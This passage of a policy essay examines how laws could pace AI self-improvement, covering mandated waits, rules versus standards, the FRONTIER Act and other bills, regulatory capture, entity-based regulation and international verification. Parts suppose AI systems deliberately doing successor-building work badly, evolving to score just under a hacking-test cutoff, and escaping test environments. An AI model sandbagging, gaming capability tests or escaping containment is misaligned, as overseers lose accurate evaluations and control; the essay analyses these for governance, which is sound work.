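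Evaluators would need much better access than they have now. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that laboratories have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even complete records would miss some of what happens, since a safety researcher could get an idea from the new model and mention it to a colleague over lunch.

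Other critics say rivals won't slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites Anthropic's statement that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among several well-funded laboratories in several countries. Hot Air argues that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, and notes that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI is 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index.

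A law would at least stop American companies from gaining on each other by skipping the wait. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months. If all work stopped during a 75-day wait, a six-month lead would be gone in the third generation. If older models kept working as in the second table, each 60-day generation would take only 15 days longer, and the same lead would last about 12 generations. Gould and Bostock's total delay of 126 days is also shorter than six months. A wait of this length delays development too little to gain much time, so it is also unlikely to lose the lead. An agency that lengthened the wait enough to gain a year or two would have to take the objection about China much more seriously.

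Waiting also delays treatments that would save lives. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, putting this off by 126 days would lead to about 3.5 million more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the wait would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8.2 billion people by about 0.04 percentage points. I think four months of well-used safety work could plausibly do that, but someone who considers such a catastrophe extremely unlikely, or expects companies to waste the time, could reasonably disagree.

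Other critics think a wait is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling again for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that an international agreement is probably necessary because the American lead is nowhere near that long. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate. If negotiations failed, it would favor resuming as slowly as possible without losing to China.

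Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi complains that this leaves unclear whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone.

The critics are right on the narrower point that 60 to 90 days won't provide years of extra time. The power to block models at capability thresholds might, because a block lasts until the safeguards are good enough. Amodei's plan therefore depends mostly on that power, and on an agency willing to use it against companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

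### Whether AI systems would choose to wait

Capable AI systems might slow the loop themselves. People worry about building AI smarter than themselves because it might not share their goals and might be able to override them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system able to build a smarter successor would face the same danger. Unless it knew how to make the successor share its goals, it might lose everything it cared about, so it would have good reason not to build one. It would have the same reason not to rewrite itself if the rewrite might change what it wants.

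A sufficiently capable AI would not necessarily try to improve itself. If it has goals and understands that self-improvement could put them at risk, it may have reason to avoid it, even if it is neither kind nor obedient.

Salib's argument that AI systems would be reluctant to improve themselves probably doesn't cover the systems that matter most at the moment. An agent in a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's proposes a change because its instructions tell it to, and nothing suggests that it weighs the effect on its own future. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and helps to build its own successors, and no general reluctance has prevented this. Salib could reply that today's systems aren't yet capable enough to see the danger, but then the reluctance would come late, perhaps after people had lost the ability to slow self-improvement down.

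Some kinds of self-improvement also carry little of this risk. An AI system that gives itself better tools or more computing power keeps the same weights, and so presumably much the same goals. It could become far more capable this way without having to trust a new system whose goals might differ from its own. A system might also solve the alignment problem for its own successors before people solve it for the systems they build, and it would then no longer have this reason to hold back.

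Competition weakens the argument further. If one system refuses to help build its successor, its developer can retrain it or use another that agrees, so developers would tend to keep the systems that don't object. A system that expected this might pretend to help while deliberately doing the work badly. That would slow progress, but the developer would already have lost a good deal of control over the system.

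## Who sets the limits and how they are revised

Somebody has to choose numbers such as a compute threshold of 10^26 operations or a 60-day wait, and somebody will have to change them as AI improves. Lawmakers can instead use a phrase such as "unreasonable risk", but then somebody has to decide what it means for each new system.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which fix a limit in advance, and standards, which use a general phrase that someone interprets case by case. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule. If the law instead bans driving at an unreasonable speed, it sets a standard, and a court may decide only after a crash that 80 was too fast in fog.

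The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the main difference between rules and standards is when someone works out what the law requires. Rules take more work to write because officials have to study the problem beforehand, while standards take more work to use because each company has to predict what the standard requires and each judge or regulator has to interpret it. Rules therefore take less work overall for conduct that happens often in much the same form, and standards take less for conduct that is rare or varied.

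Fast-changing technology gives a rule less time to repay the cost of writing it. Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, c the extra cost of each case under a standard, n the number of cases a year, and T the years before the rule goes out of date. The rule is cheaper if

n × T × c > F

Suppose five companies each release four frontier models a year, F is $2 million and c is $200,000. The rule pays for itself after ten models, or six months. If it's out of date in four months, it will have covered only six or seven models, and a standard would have been cheaper. But an agent that changes itself six times a day, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, makes 42 changes in a week, so a rule for those changes could pay for itself even if it lasted only a week. The dollar figures are invented, but they suggest using standards for whole models and rules for the changes a system makes to itself.

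A standard that a court applies only after a disaster is of little use against catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have outside verifiers apply a standard while companies are still developing and using their models. The verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

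Whether a model passes a cost-benefit test can depend on the probability of a disaster, which nobody knows how to measure. Suppose a model would add $100 billion to the economy but might cause a disaster that kills a million people. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 lives, or $1.3 billion at $13 million a life, roughly the figure US agencies use, and the model passes easily. At a chance of 1 in 100, the expected loss rises to $130 billion, more than the model would add to the economy, so it fails.

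### Cases nobody foresaw

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general terms have an "open texture". They apply clearly to some cases, but sooner or later a case arises that the rule's drafters didn't foresee. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart pointed out that the drafters haven't settled their aim for such a case, because they never had to choose between a quiet park and the children's fun, so an official has to make that choice for them.

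"Loss of control" is likely to produce many such cases. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute, interprets it to include any escape from a test environment and recommends that the sponsors make that explicit. Even with that change, it would be unclear whether the incident in which Anthropic's models hacked three companies counts as an escape, because a setup error had already given the models internet access.

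An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, does define a loss-of-control scenario. It is enough that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", so a chatbot that answers in English when asked for French would qualify. That definition does little harm in a programme that collects test data, but it is too broad to use as a trigger for shutting a model down.

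The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous about when the government can halt a model. It requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A government lawyer could argue that a risk is present whenever a model poses one, however distant the harm. A developer's lawyer would reply that "imminent" must mean the harm is close. A model that steadily improves its successors might meet the government's test for years without ever meeting the developer's.

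### Who can move the line

Some of these arrangements have a general threshold that someone can change. Others leave the decision to whoever judges each model.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress, after a proposal from the Energy Secretary | No deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A Commerce Department official, who can only raise the compute threshold | At least 180 days after publishing the final regulation |
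| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts a change |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, for each model before release | As long as each approval takes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | As long as the case takes |
| Company framework | The company | Immediately |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a government testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution and the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a yearly plan that accounts for more efficient algorithms, so the department could report every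 year that the threshold was out of date but could not change it on its own.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If better methods cut the computation an ability needs by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4.6 × 10^22 by then, roughly 1/2,200 of the threshold. Leaving the decision to Congress makes elected officials responsible for it, but they may not act in time. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, which Obernolte called "a frustratingly slow process".

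Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the compute threshold at least every two years. The official must set it to cover models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, the official would have to lower the threshold to cover them, but the bill only allows increases. The Canary Institute wants the sponsors to reverse this.

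The bill's licensed verifiers could adapt faster. To get a licence, a verifier would have to propose its tests and explain how it would keep them current as the technology changes. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete. The Foundation for American Innovation defends this arrangement because it uses specialists' expertise and capacity while Commerce sets the licensing criteria.

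The FRONTIER Act would give an Under Secretary 180 days to write the main regulations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions creates the post, and the Canary Institute adds that the bill provides no money for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that metrics for recursive self-improvement and a system of certified assessors didn't yet exist.

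Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that in effect formalises the Trump administration's current practice. Licensing lets the regulator respond to an ability that nobody had listed, and the company gets an answer before release. But approval for release comes late if the company mainly uses the model in-house to build the next one.

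Anthropic's draft bill sets the strictest test for government intervention. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would be the only US agency that could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order one.

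The European Commission can raise or lower its 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. That's quick for legislation, but AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months.

Companies can rewrite their own frameworks at any time. Since 2025, Anthropic has replaced a threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job with one for replacing its whole research staff. Under the old wording, the company would have had to take its survey about Claude Mythos Preview more seriously, because a few researchers thought the model could do an entry-level job or soon might.

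The company may have had good reasons for the change. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of significantly changing its framework, but it wouldn't need permission first.

States could also tighten an outdated federal limit. The July bill would have stopped them from adding certain duties for developers, but Trahan's revision would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of a proposed three-year block on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

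Companies might then face many different limits, and it can be hard to judge which law is "more protective". A state law might cover more models than federal law, starting at 10^25 training operations instead of 10^26, but give developers 15 days to report an incident instead of three.

### Designs that stop just short

When a limit is precise, companies know exactly how far they can go. In October 2022, US export rules restricted powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second but was otherwise nearly the same. The Commerce Department didn't close this loophole until October 2023.

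A self-improving system could exploit gaps in a capability test without anyone intending it. Suppose the system keeps the versions of an agent that complete the most work, but rejects any that score above 40% on a hacking test. If hacking skills help with that work, the surviving versions may score just under 40% while getting better at kinds of hacking the test doesn't cover. Changing the test often would make this harder, but someone would then need the power to change it without asking Congress each time.

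### Capture, abuse and vagueness

Companies have a strong incentive to lobby whoever can change the limits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Established companies can do this by supporting rules that they can afford to follow and newcomers can't. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% of the budget for a start-up that spends $100 million.

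A regulator can answer much of this by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act requires only "very large" developers to hire a licensed verifier, and the Canary Institute estimates that there are about five of them. Those companies would bear most of the cost, although a growing rival would eventually have to pay too. Sacks's charge is a good reason to examine who has to comply, but a proposal can be sound even if its author would benefit from it.

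Critics of Anthropic's draft bill say the company wrote weak rules for itself. In comments collected by Zvi, Nathan Calvin says the government would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent an imminent catastrophe. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin thinks the bill would leave people less protected than they are under existing law.

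Verifiers can also be captured by the companies they audit. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay evaluators that are registered with the government but don't need a licence. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would need a licence and could lose it if a model it had approved proved to have inadequate safeguards. But a verifier would still have only about five possible clients, so annoying one could lose it a fifth of its market.

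Giving the government more power creates a different danger, because a president could use it against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock accepts that someone who cares about safety might want weaker emergency powers if they distrust the executive branch.

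The FRONTIER Act tries to limit such abuse. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order to halt a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and the developer could also go to court. These are sensible protections against an official with a grudge, but they suit a temporary emergency better than a lasting capability, because officials would have to justify the order again every three months even though the model remained just as capable.

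Making the regulator independent of the president would be another safeguard, but the Canary Institute notes that the Supreme Court recently ended agency officials' protections against removal.

Courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning or to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and guess whether it was risky enough. The court said it didn't doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did.

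That distinction suggests that an order that names one model and spells out its restrictions would be fairly safe from a vagueness challenge. A ban on superintelligence with prison terms of up to 20 years would be more vulnerable if the law didn't specify which humans a system had to match.

A lawsuit can lead lawmakers to change a law even if no court rules on it. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

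### Regulating the developer instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. For example, a law could cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on broad AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies change more slowly than models and that legislators understand spending better than training methods.

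The proposal to regulate developers rather than models solves a problem with self-improvement. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold. A law that covers models has to specify whether the successor inherits its parent's status, and whether the next generation does too. These rules are unnecessary if the law covers the developer.

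Applying a law to companies based on their spending also gives them less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities. If a law applies only once someone finds such an ability, a company can stay outside it by not testing. A large company that is already covered because of its spending gains much less by skipping the tests.

But the law still has to specify what a covered company must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular disclosure of "major new capabilities", and extra disclosure when a company makes a major decision likely to bring a "substantial capability gain". The company would first judge which gains are substantial, as part of its own risk assessment. GPT-6 Astra's jump from 15% to 38% on Irregular's hacking challenges surely counts, but a rise from 15% to 18% might not.

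Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that these measurement problems remain, but argue that a law shouldn't have to solve them before it can apply to anyone. That is a good argument for disclosure. As a limit on what a company may build, however, the proposal mostly leaves the company to draw the capability line in its own risk assessment, and an outsider would still need the power to reject a line that was too lenient.

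The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. Large developers would choose their own risk thresholds, though their frameworks would have to meet minimum requirements. The largest would also need a verifier to judge their safeguards acceptable.

A law can also miss companies it should cover. The July bill counts a frontier developer as "large" only if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company that spent $20 billion on self-improving AI and sold nothing would have to produce transparency and incident reports, but would not need a published safety framework, an annual audit or a licensed verifier. This gap is serious for self-improvement because such a company might plan to keep its models in-house until they were very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

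Neither test would cover a small company that downloaded an open model and let it improve its own hacking tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities could spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. Regulating developers makes most sense for the few companies where AI already does much of the research. Small self-modifying systems would need a separate rule based on what the systems do.

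### Making a limit hold across borders

A country can set limits for foreign developers who want customers there. The FRONTIER Act would cover models that companies make available or use in US interstate or foreign commerce, and the EU regulates models on its market. Neither approach gives officials much power over a foreign laboratory that uses a model only to build that model's successors.

Governments can also control chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later the department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, on a trade blacklist.

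A limit on training compute would face the same kinds of evasion, so regulators would need to know who was using the chips as well as where the chips were. Even good records would miss an agent that improved its own tools, because that takes very little computation.

An international agreement could cover work that market rules and chip controls miss. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. These measurements would help in negotiations, because a government can't give other countries much assurance about its laboratories without knowing what they are doing.

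An agreement between rival governments would probably have to rely on rules, because countries like the United States and China have no court that both would trust to decide whether a laboratory's risk was unreasonable. Arms control treaties have often dealt with this by counting things that inspectors can check, even when the count is crude. The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many.

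An AI agreement might limit the size of training runs and let inspectors visit large data centres. Suppose a forbidden run takes 90 days. If inspectors visit every 180 days, the run has an even chance of starting and finishing between two inspections. If they visited every 30 days, they would have about three chances to find it, provided they knew about the building. If better methods cut the run to ten days a couple of years later, monthly inspections would miss it about two times in three.

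Governments that agree to limit AI capabilities would need a quick way to revise their agreement. New START let a joint commission agree on technical changes without new ratification, as long as they didn't affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. Lowering a compute limit or requiring more frequent inspections would affect those obligations, so a commission for AI would need broader powers than New START's had.
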